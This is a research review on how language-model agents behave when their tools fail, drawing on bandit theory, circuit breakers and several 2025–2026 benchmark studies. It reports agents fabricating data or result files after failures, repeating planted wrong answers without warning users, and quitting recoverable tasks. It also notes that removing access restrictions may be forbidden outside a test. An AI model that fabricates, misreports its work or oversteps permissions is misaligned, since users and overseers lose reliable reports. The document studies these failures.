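For a tool that works 95% of the time and an alternative that works half the time, this comes to about −0.012, or roughly one percentage point. The error is small on average but unevenly spread. In 2.5% of cases, the good tool fails and the poor one succeeds, so the good tool's average is zero. An agent that always picks the higher average will then never return to the good tool, because the poor tool's average includes a success and can't fall to zero.

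These results concern bad luck with an option whose quality stays the same. In an outage, the early failures are accurate evidence that later goes out of date, and an agent that has stopped trying the tool will also miss that change. People may cope with change better than the theory suggests. In two experiments by Biele, Erev and Ert, reported in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, the quality of the options changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid the risky option.

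### Two failures and a switch

Suppose an agent rates its main search service at 0.95 and a backup at 0.5, where a rating is the agent's estimate of the chance that a call returns something usable. It always uses the service with the higher rating. After each call to the main service it moves the rating 30% of the way towards the outcome $x$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + 0.3\,(x - r).$$

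To keep the example simple, the backup's rating is correct and doesn't move.

| Event | Rating of the main service | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outage | 0.95 | Main service |
| First failure | 0.67 | Main service |
| Second failure | 0.47 | Backup |
| Main service recovers | 0.47 | Backup |
| One successful probe, if the agent makes one | 0.63 | Main service |

Without the probe, the rating stays at 0.47 forever, and the agent can expect about 50 usable results over the next hundred tasks instead of 95. The rating fairly summarizes all the results the agent has seen, with recent calls weighted more heavily. Denrell proves that when a lower rating leads to fewer tries, this kind of updating produces the same downward bias as plain averaging.

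A long record of success doesn't prevent this. Two failures in a row multiply any rating by 0.49, so even a service with a perfect score drops below 0.5. The agent can also get stuck without an outage. If the main service fails independently on one call in twenty, chance alone will make the agent stop using it after about 400 calls on average.

In the opposite case, the main service has permanently closed but the agent still rates it at 0.95. The agent calls it, fails twice and switches. This overestimate wastes two calls, whereas the underestimate loses 45 results in every hundred tasks.

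Slower learning helps up to a point. An agent that moved its rating by only 10% each time would need seven straight failures before it switched, so a brief fault wouldn't make it switch. But it would also waste seven calls on a dead service instead of two. Denrell and March found a general trade-off: whatever protects a learner from rejecting good options too early also makes it persist longer with bad ones.

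### When a probe is worth its cost

A probe is an action taken mainly to learn whether something works. The agent in the example could probe by giving its next real task to the main service. Let $p$ be the chance that the service has recovered and $N$ the number of tasks that will follow. The probe succeeds with probability $0.95p$, where the backup would have succeeded with probability 0.5. If it succeeds, the agent returns to the main service and gains 0.45 of a result on each later task. The probe is worthwhile if

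$$0.95p \times 0.45N > 0.5 - 0.95p.$$

If the failed service has a 30% chance of recovery, two later tasks are enough to justify retrying it, but at 5% the agent needs 22. On the last task of the day, the agent has no later task in which to use what it learns, so it should use whichever service it expects to work.

A throwaway query is usually better than a real task because a failure wastes only a few seconds. If the chance of recovery is 30% and ten tasks remain, such a query is worth about 1.3 extra results. A health check may take even less time. The formula leaves out the option of probing later, when the service has had more time to recover, and the effect of failed probes on the rating. After four consecutive failures the rating is 0.23, and one success raises it only to 0.46, still below the backup's rating. An agent that probes twice during the outage will therefore need two successes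 afterwards to return to the service.

An agent that always chooses the higher-rated option never tries a lower-rated one to learn more about it, however small the expected loss. By the agent's own figures, giving one more task to the main service at 0.47 instead of the backup at 0.5 would lose it about 0.03 of a result. It still chooses the backup because it considers only the next outcome and puts no value on what it could learn. Some standard algorithms correct for this by adding a bonus to options with few observations. Nie and colleagues compared one of these algorithms with the simple rule in simulations. The bias against the best option soon disappeared with the bonus, but it levelled off without disappearing under the simple rule, which sometimes kept choosing a worse option.

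Probing works less well for rare harms. An outage shows up on the first call, but a payment service that double-charges 2% of the time has a 36% chance of processing 50 payments without a fault. One correct payment is almost no evidence that the service is safe, and each probe risks a double charge. Idempotency keys work better because they limit the harm even if the agent doesn't know how often the fault occurs.

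### Circuit breakers

Software engineers use a standard pattern, the circuit breaker, to temporarily stop calling a failing service. Fowler (2014) describes it in *Circuit Breaker* and credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising it. A circuit breaker is code that sits between a program and a remote service. While the circuit is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, five in Fowler's example, the circuit opens and every further call returns an error immediately, without reaching the service. This saves the program from waiting on calls that will probably fail and gives the service a chance to recover.

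A breaker that did only this would have the same flaw as the agent in the worked example. Fowler notes that resetting it would require outside intervention. Software breakers therefore usually have a third state, called half-open. After a set time, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the circuit closes and the failure count returns to zero, and if it fails, the wait starts again. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker* describes a version that lets a limited number of calls through at this stage.

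Suppose the search agent has a breaker that opens at 10:03 and retries every ten minutes. The trials at 10:13, 10:23 and 10:33 fail, and the one at 10:43 succeeds, three minutes after the service came back. This works without an estimate of how long the outage will last, and one success restores normal use no matter how many failures came before.

*Distributed Application Architecture Patterns* warns that a badly tuned circuit breaker can stay open far longer than the service is down, or trip on faults that would have cleared anyway. Lumigo (2019), summarising Amazon's advice to engineers, adds that breakers make testing harder and can lengthen recovery. Fowler suggests different thresholds for different errors and says some errors shouldn't trip the breaker at all. For agents, a malformed query is a good example, since waiting won't fix it.

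A breaker inside an agent's harness could also create false evidence. While the circuit is open, the agent gets errors from calls that never reached the service. If the agent in the worked example counted two of these errors after its two real failures, its rating would fall to 0.23, even though it had learned nothing new about the service. A single successful call would then no longer be enough to restore the rating. Fowler's code raises a distinct error when the circuit is open, and an agent would need to see that distinction in the text it reads.

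### Do language models go back?

A language model doesn't necessarily update a rating by 30%, so whether agents get stuck like this is an empirical question. Some evidence suggests they might. *Failing to Explore (2026)* found that language models systematically explore too little and commit too early in three interactive tasks with a limited number of moves. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making? (2026)* observed that GPT tended to turn early outcomes into rules and then follow them in a gambling game.

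*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents (2025)* uses a measure of this problem called suffix failure. An agent has a suffix failure at a given step if it never chooses the best option from that step to the end of the run. The agent in the worked example has one from the moment the main service recovers. But general studies of exploration don't show what happens when a tool that an agent has used successfully breaks and later works again.

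Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, comes much closer. The test borrows from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people learn a rule for sorting cards and the experimenter changes the rule without warning. Ye repeatedly asked agents to find a meeting time and draft an email about it. To find a free slot, the agents had three groups of five tools, which all took the same inputs and differed only in their names and descriptions. Only one group worked at any time. Calls to the other groups returned a failure with no details, and the wording gave no clue about which group worked.

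Group A worked for the first 15 turns, and group B for the next 25. Ye saved the session and continued it in three versions: one where A became reliable again, one where group C worked for the first time, and a control where B stayed reliable. After 25 more turns, each version split into three again, giving nine 90-turn paths that shared their early history. Ye ran this tree 16 times per model. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working slot tool, used the supporting tools it needed and took no forbidden action such as sending the email.

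The table shows the 25 turns after the return to A or the shift to C. "Share" is the proportion of slot-finding calls that went to the working group.

| Model | Return to A: share | Return to A: turns completed | Shift to C: share | Shift to C: turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 82% | 99% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 75% | 40% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 74% | 23% | 39% |
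| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 100% | 25% | 87% |

All four models did better with the old group than with the new one. Ye did not find the poor results after the return to A that we would expect under a strong avoidance hypothesis, in which agents refuse to use a tool that has failed many times.

A high share after the return doesn't always mean that an agent switched back to A, because some agents had never stopped calling it. When B stayed reliable, mimo-v2.5 sent it only 40% of its calls. In one run, it was still calling A twice as often as B at the end of B's 25 turns, although A had been failing throughout. Its 82% share after the return probably reflects a habit of calling A that happened to become correct. GPT-5.5 also kept using several groups, which explains how it completed every turn while sending only about half its calls to the working group.

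The DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs are better evidence of a real return to A. In 12 of the 16 runs, the model was sending at least 80% of its calls to B just before the shift. Even if the other four runs completed every turn after A recovered, those 12 must have completed at least about two thirds of theirs, which required calling A again. By the same reasoning, the ten Gemini runs that had mostly moved to B completed at least 58% of their turns after A recovered. Ye also ran Claude Opus 4.8 six times on a path that went from A to B to C and back to A, and the model sent 97% of its calls to A after the path returned there.

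The shift to C was harder because some agents persisted with the groups that had failed and neglected the one they hadn't tried. One mimo-v2.5 agent responded to the change by more than doubling its calls to A and B, without trying C once. A DeepSeek agent that had stuck with A since the start wrote "All failed", took a time from the time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. This behaviour fits Denrell and March's bias against novel options better than fear of tools that had failed, though agents that had tried C early on had also seen it fail.

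Ye reran one path on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a clearer error message that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable. Neither model adapted noticeably better, although there were only five runs of one and four of the other.

Some models did much better when they were told what to do after a failure. In the adaptive prompt, Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. Ye scored accuracy by multiplying together an agent's shares after each shift.

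| Model | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .14 | .86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .38 | .74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .25 | .32 |
| mimo-v2.5 | .13 | .15 |

GPT-5.5's jump in score overstates the practical gain, because the model was already completing most turns and the score penalises calling spare tools alongside the right one, which the prompt forbids. But the prompt also eliminated the turns, previously 18% of the total, on which GPT-5.5 missed a newly working group entirely. In one DeepSeek run with the prompt, when B stopped working, the agent tried B, then A, then C within a single turn, and used C from then on.

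Under the prompt's rule, the agent in the worked example would return to the main service after two tasks on average, because it would switch after every failure and the backup fails half the time. The rule would not help an agent whose backup always works but gives less complete results, because that agent would never see a failure and so would never switch back.

Ye's test has the same gap. Whenever A recovered, the group the agent had been using stopped working, which gave the agent a reason to look elsewhere. No version had A recover while B kept working, which is the situation where the hot stove effect should be strongest. The tools were also harmless lookups, so the results are weak evidence about payments or other actions that an agent might avoid repeating.

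Agents showed more persistence than avoidance in other tests too. Tian and colleagues found that after a tool failed, agents retried it in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped outright in fewer than 12%. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway (2026)* found that agents rarely stop querying a source even after judging it useless.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found a few agents giving up too early. They gave coding agents a tool for handing a blocked task to a human, and in one condition the agents' working environment failed twice and then recovered. In ten runs out of roughly 800, the agent handed over the task without having changed any code, when one more try would have worked. Nine of the ten runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, which succeeded on 63.7% of recoverable faults with the handoff tool and 70.1% without it. On faults that needed outside help,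 agents without the handoff tool made an average of 39 more calls after they had seen enough to know they were stuck.

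## What agents do just after a tool fails

Researchers who break an agent's tools on purpose have seen agents quit after one recoverable error, repeat the failed call, report results they never obtained, and pass on wrong results without comment. They have also seen agents recover. Quitting most resembles helplessness, but an agent can quit without having lost confidence in itself or its tools.

### Giving up

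In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it "strategic defeatism" when an agent abandons a task after a temporary tool error instead of retrying or working around it. They tested agents on 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, including a messaging app, a shop and a stock-trading service. The agents had more than 300 tools, many of which depended on the results of others, and simulated faults such as network trouble made some calls fail. Three human volunteers did the same tasks with the same tools.

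| | Tasks solved | Working calls per task | Failed calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 2.55 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 3.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 10.23 | 0.68 |
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 10.11 | 0.51 |

In one case, the user asked GPT-5.1 to like a contact's latest post. The agent found the post and tried to like it, but got a network error that ended "please try again". Instead of retrying, it told the user that a network issue had kept it from completing the action. In the reference solution, the agent calls a tool that speeds up the app's network, repeats the request and succeeds.

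GPT-5.1 was right to attribute the failure to the network, and its report was honest. Its mistake was to treat a fault it could have fixed as the end of the task. Nothing in the exchange suggests that it thought badly of its own abilities. (The discussion of strategic defeatism names GPT-5 as the model most prone to it, while the results table and this case name GPT-5.1, which is presumably the model that Li and colleagues ran.)

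The low number of calls is weak evidence of defeatism. A call that hits a network error counts as failed under the paper's definitions, and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.31 failed calls and 0.02 malformed calls per task. So at most a third of its runs could have included an error of any kind. But it failed 81% of its runs, which means at least 48% of all runs failed without any error for the agent to react to.

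Overconfidence is one possible explanation, because it also reduces the number of calls. Li and colleagues describe its most common form as a "clean-slate" bias, in which an agent assumes an application starts out empty. For example, the agent adds the requested items to a shopping cart and pays without checking whether the cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. They considered this the most pervasive failure in the benchmark, ahead of strategic defeatism.

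Making agents continue is a more direct way to find out whether they quit too soon. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. Agents could see only the tools they searched for, and each task needed a chain of at least five calls. In some runs, the environment blocked possible routes to the answer by replacing a necessary tool with one that returned an error, returned nonsense, or did a related but different job. At least one route always remained open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest.

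Whenever an agent in a blocked task was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than 5 percentage points and still scored far lower than on unblocked tasks. If agents had been quitting just before solutions they could have found, the instructions should have helped more. The instructions might not help an agent that expected to fail, because it might continue without trying anything useful.

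The agents kept working, and their mistakes suggest that the problem was simply poor tool choice. When an agent made an unhelpful call in a failed run with blocking, it had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward in 71% of cases. Agents tended to use whatever they had found most recently and overlook better tools they had found earlier.

Whether a model retries can also depend on where the error appears in its record. In their first study, Woo and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on a transient error that called for a retry. When the error stayed in the tool's reply, where harnesses normally leave it, five of the models repeated the call in between 0% and 37% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 98%. The researchers then deleted the failed exchange and described the same error in a note attached to the user's request. With the note, the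 other five models acted correctly almost every time, and they improved even when it gave no advice.

The note described the same failure but reversed the behaviour, so the reluctance is hard to explain as a settled belief that the tool had stopped working for good or that the model couldn't use it. The scoring counted every response except a retry as a miss, so some of the models that didn't retry may have tried something else.

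### Repeating the failed call

*Feedback That Backfires* examined the opposite problem in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each test item, it measured how likely a model was to write a particular faulty call given each of three versions of the record. The first version stopped before the attempt, the second added the call and its error message, and the third added the call and a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded", that didn't show whether the call had worked.

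Let $a$ be the faulty call, $C$ the record before the attempt, $C_{\text{fail}}$ the record with the error and $C_{\text{neutral}}$ the record with the neutral reply. The change in the log-probability of writing the call again then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid C_{\text{fail}})}{P(a\mid C)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid C_{\text{neutral}})}{P(a\mid C)}+\log\frac{P(a\mid C_{\text{fail}})}{P(a\mid C_{\text{neutral}})}.$$

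The first term on the right is the effect of having the text of the call in the record. The second is the effect of learning that the call failed. If the error led a model to do something else, the second term would be negative, but a repeat would become less likely overall only if the second term outweighed the first.

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the total change in the tendency to repeat a failed call on simulated office tasks was +13.91. The text of the call contributed +11.67 and the error message +2.24. Across the models, the text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message may have made repetition slightly more likely in the office tasks because it named the tool and the argument again. When the models repaired faulty programs, the error output pushed them slightly away from the faulty code, but the text of that code pulled them toward repeating it far more strongly.

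When the models chose among four candidate calls, their average probability of picking the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When each model instead wrote its most likely text, it reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items on average, compared with none before the attempt. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the call, although its probability rose for them too.

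One model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, also worked through 24 tasks freely. With the normal record, 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. Deleting failed attempts from the record raised this to 80%, because the model always wrote its most likely text and saw the same record after a failure as before it. Preventing the model from writing any string that had already failed cut the figure to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks. The model was mostly copying when it repeated a call, though someone watching might think it was confident that the call would work.

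Exact repetition is much rarer in larger models. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Four in five trials were set up to include one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value. After the fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but made three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8%. When they kept calling the same tool, they usually changed the arguments, which can be a sensible way to find out what is wrong.

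Models can also keep calling a tool when they should stop, and the position of the error again affects how often they do. Woo and colleagues gave models errors that no retry could fix, such as a permission denial. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the error stayed in its usual place, but in only 2% when the researchers deleted the failed exchange and described it in a note attached to the user's request. The same change had made other models retry properly. When the researchers kept the exchange and put the note in a new user message after it, Llama-3.3-70B stopped every time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem, and adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note didn't help in any of 60 cases.

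### Inventing a result

An agent that can't get the data it needs may make it up. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks in which it had to fetch data from a service and write a result file, but the service refused access. The agent still wrote a result file in two of the six tasks when running on Qwen3-8B, and in three when running on Qwen3-32B. It must have invented the contents, since it never received the data. When the software serving the model added a note that retrying couldn't fix the error and that the agent should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in every task and wrote no files with either model.

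Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and set up nine kinds of fault across 2,100 runs. Every task had another route to the answer. They classed a run as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that data was unavailable, stated no result or gave no answer.

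| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one example, a query returned only half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added them up and reported a total of \$32,000, when the true figure was \$48,750. The rows were real, but the agent falsely believed it had all of them. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data.

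A separate experiment tested whether the content of a failed tool's reply affected how often agents fabricated. The same tool failed at the same point in each run, and only its reply varied. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The figures for partial data probably understate the danger, because more than a quarter of these faults in the main experiment changed nothing, for example when the query returned only one row.

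Agents fabricated more often after few retries than after many. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted retries. Incomplete data doesn't look like a failure, so runs with incomplete data fall into the low-retry group. But agents also rarely repeated calls that returned incomplete or malformed results, doing so at most once in 91% of runs.

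Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% without changing the share of correct answers. Telling agents to report missing data and never make up a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall, but it didn't help with incomplete data, since agents can't report gaps they haven't noticed.

The results for denied permissions show how a test's rules can make agents look as if they have given up. Kaynar and colleagues initially blocked agents from changing a file's permissions. When they lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 was capable of getting past the fault, but the block had prevented it from doing so. Outside a test, an agent that removes an access restriction may be doing something its user has forbidden.

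### Trusting a wrong result

Agents notice error messages far more reliably than they notice wrong values. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases when the tool had worked correctly.

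Three of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well. Kraishan also told two Claude models to check whether each result was what they expected, but this didn't make them better at spotting wrong values.

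These rates depend on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. Such silence appears to be common. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put a plausible error in the results of three tools and tested whether 14 models repeated it in their final answers. They also identified the items each model could answer correctly without the tool.

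| Tool | Repeated the error | Repeated it on items the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarized documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems alone, but on those it could solve, it adopted the executor's wrong number 60.2% of the time. On a subset of the search questions, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the planted answer about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had been right without searching.

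An agent that gives up a correct answer may be overrating the tool or underrating its own work. Adoption rates can't show which, because the final answer is the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted wrong numbers from the code executor in 40.2% of cases, but in only 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user. The user condition also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to call, but it shows that the models could reject these numbers.

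The agents often rejected the tool's error in their written reasoning. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from the code executor, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of cases and gave the correct value there in 64% to 73%. Across the 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated an error from search or the code executor included a warning to the user. If reasoning and answers can differ this much, researchers can't safely infer what an agent believes from either one alone.

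Asking six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls only modestly reduced how often they adopted wrong results. The rate fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor. Accuracy changed little when the tools were right.

### Recovering

Many agents get past a fault and finish the task normally. This is hard to measure because an agent's results can vary between runs even without a fault. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, three of the four faults made little difference.

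| Fault | Runs that matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Wrong value | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.47 |

Agents took more steps after a fault than without one, which is evidence against a general loss of effort. The averages could still hide a few runs in which the agent gave up early. The good result for wrong values is also only partly reassuring, because the comparison covers only changes the agent made to its environment. An agent that misread an account balance and reported the wrong figure to the user would still count as having recovered.

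Noticing a fault had no clear effect on recovery. Agents that noticed recovered in 55.6% of trials and those that didn't in 55.7%. Wrong values skew this comparison because they are the hardest fault to notice and one of the easier ones to recover from. After adjusting for the type of fault, Kraishan found that noticing was associated with better recovery, but after also adjusting for the model, the association was too weak to be sure of.

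Agents can also recover from misleading information if accurate information follows. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that require combining facts from several pages, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 when searches returned no evidence, and 4.7 when every search returned passages from the wrong pages. When an early result was misleading but later ones were accurate, it scored 39.1, recovering most but not all of its performance. The models tested are old by current standards, and the strongest was GPT-4o.

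Agents sometimes fail to recover from a tool error because they don't know what kind of fault has occurred. Woo and colleagues built software that detects tool errors and adds a note telling the model whether to retry, change the call or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with both temporary and permanent faults, this raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success rate on temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. Someone who saw only its results without the note could easily have concluded that the model was unable to cope with tool failures.

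The software correctly identified the type of fault in only about 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version with perfect knowledge of the fault did better still, by 17 to 19 points. Neither version made a measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Those tasks involve many steps, and correcting one may not be enough to change the final state.

### How much of this is helplessness

Agents often stop without an answer. In the runs by Kaynar and colleagues, honest failures were more than twice as common as fabrications. Even when the fault was a timeout, network error or locked database, and each retry had a 50% chance of working, agents failed honestly in 25% to 39% of runs. These figures are an upper limit on helplessness, because they include agents that tried hard without succeeding. Lack of ability probably explains many of the honest failures, since Llama-3.1-8B failed this way in 55.2%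 of all runs with faults and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18.1%.

The rates of over-trust don't show how often agents go wrong in normal use either. A search tool that always returns a planted error is much less reliable than a real one, and an agent that mostly meets timeouts will have fewer chances to believe false data. Over-trust is still easier to establish than helplessness. When a model adopts a wrong number on a problem it can solve alone, researchers know it could have answered correctly. To establish helplessness in a model that stops after an error, they would need to show that it could have continued and that it stopped because it expected to fail.

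Attempts to get agents to continue suggest that expecting further effort to fail is seldom the main obstacle. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, urging agents to continue raised most agents' scores by less than 5 points, and in the handoff study by Chen and colleagues, only about ten runs in 800 ended too early. ComplexMCP describes a clear example of an agent giving up too early but doesn't report how often this followed an error. Helplessness may still be a problem for particular models, since GPT-5.1 and several open models stopped much more readily than others.

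None of these experiments shows that an agent carried a belief about its abilities into later work. Most measured the agent's next step or its final answer on the same task, not its effort on a later one, and compared runs with faults to runs without them instead of making a yoked comparison. Kraishan's trials came closest to testing what happens afterwards, because the timed-out tool worked again on the next call. Agents then did about as well as usual, but a single timeout is a minor failure, and the final state doesn't show whether an agent avoided the tool.

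In ComplexMCP, Li and colleagues recorded that GPT-5.1 gave up when it couldn't like a post. This also leaves open whether the model learned anything from the failure. To find out, they would have had to restore the network, ask it to like another post in the same session, and see whether it tried.

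## What agents say about their own ability after failing

An agent's actions often don't make clear what it believes about itself, so researchers have also looked at what agents say. After a failure, an agent can state a probability that it will succeed next time, accept or decline another task, or describe itself in critical or despairing language.

As with Hiroto and Seligman's students, what an agent reports about itself may not match what it does. It may put its chance of success at 80% and still decline a task because failure would have serious consequences. It may write "I am useless at this" while sending its tenth query, or drop the task without expressing any self-doubt. The competence estimate it states may therefore differ from the one it acts on.

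### Nine contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut measured both models' stated probabilities of success and their decisions. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't.

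In the main experiment, each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each offer was a Python task that paid \$1 if the code passed all its tests and cost \$1 if it didn't. The model stated its probability of success before accepting or declining. Its earlier decisions, code, results and total profit stayed in its context.

Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slight adjustments for two models released later. Each model went through all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable offers, so half the offers at each position were solvable. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, as would one that declined every offer. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

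All the models stayed overconfident. At the ninth contract they still put their average chance of success above 50%, although they could do only half of the tasks. Some models changed their decisions much more than their estimates. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, as a perfect judge would, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its estimates, and kept earning roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 gained the most from experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so a more capable model didn't always learn more.

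Sonnet 3.5 didn't get better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. It could already do this to some extent, so turning down the offers it rated lowest removed more failures than successes, but it also meant declining some contracts the model could have completed. For example, a model that accepts half its offers and earns an average of 20 cents per offer must be succeeding on 35% of all offers and failing on 15%. Since half of all offers are solvable, it's also declining 15% that it could have completed.

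### Why decisions changed more than estimates

A contractor who cares only about expected profit should accept any of these offers with a chance of success above 50%. The models' decisions fitted a threshold closely, but the threshold was higher than that. Barkan and colleagues explain this as risk aversion. Let $u(w)$ be the value that a model places on having a profit of $w$ dollars. At its threshold probability $p_T$, it is indifferent between accepting and declining:

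$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

The scale of $u$ is arbitrary, so we can set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. If a model with no profit so far accepts a contract only when its stated chance of success is above 80%, then $u(-1)=-4$, so it weighs losing a dollar four times as heavily as gaining one. When many estimates are just above this threshold, a small drop in confidence can make the model decline many more contracts.

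A model that weighed gains and losses equally but overstated its confidence would behave the same way. If it reported 80% confidence but acted as though its chance of success were 50%, its threshold would also be 80%. Barkan and colleagues take the close fit between stated confidence and decisions as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But the fit shows only that models accept more often when they report higher confidence, not that they act on the exact numbers they report.

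The instructions also encouraged caution. Models were told to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident. After each offer, they were reminded again to reflect on their past results. GPT 4.1 got the same instructions and barely changed, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Still, models given only the results might have learned less.

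Sonnet 3.5 had two biases that partly cancelled out. It was overconfident in its stated probabilities of success, but it also turned down contracts that, by those same probabilities, it would probably win. Seen alone, those refusals might suggest a lack of confidence, but given its actual results, it declined about the right number of contracts.

The models' own code failed the tests, so they were right to lower their estimates of their competence. The experiment doesn't show how a model would interpret an outage. A few of the 193 unsolved tasks may have had faulty tests, as some tasks in other coding benchmarks do, but the models were told only that their submissions were incorrect. Unlike these models, an agent that sees three 503 errors has a reason to blame the service.

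### Confidence during a long task

Barkan and colleagues also tracked confidence while agents worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real issue in a software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The instructions warned that some tasks might be extremely difficult or impossible.

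All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as agents got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Their estimates therefore became more informative at first, then less informative once confidence on the failing tasks had caught up. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

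Long coding tasks usually involve some failed commands and failing tests. If these setbacks generally lowered an agent's confidence, average estimates should have fallen during the task. Confidence could still have dropped after a particular error without showing in the averages, especially if later progress restored it.

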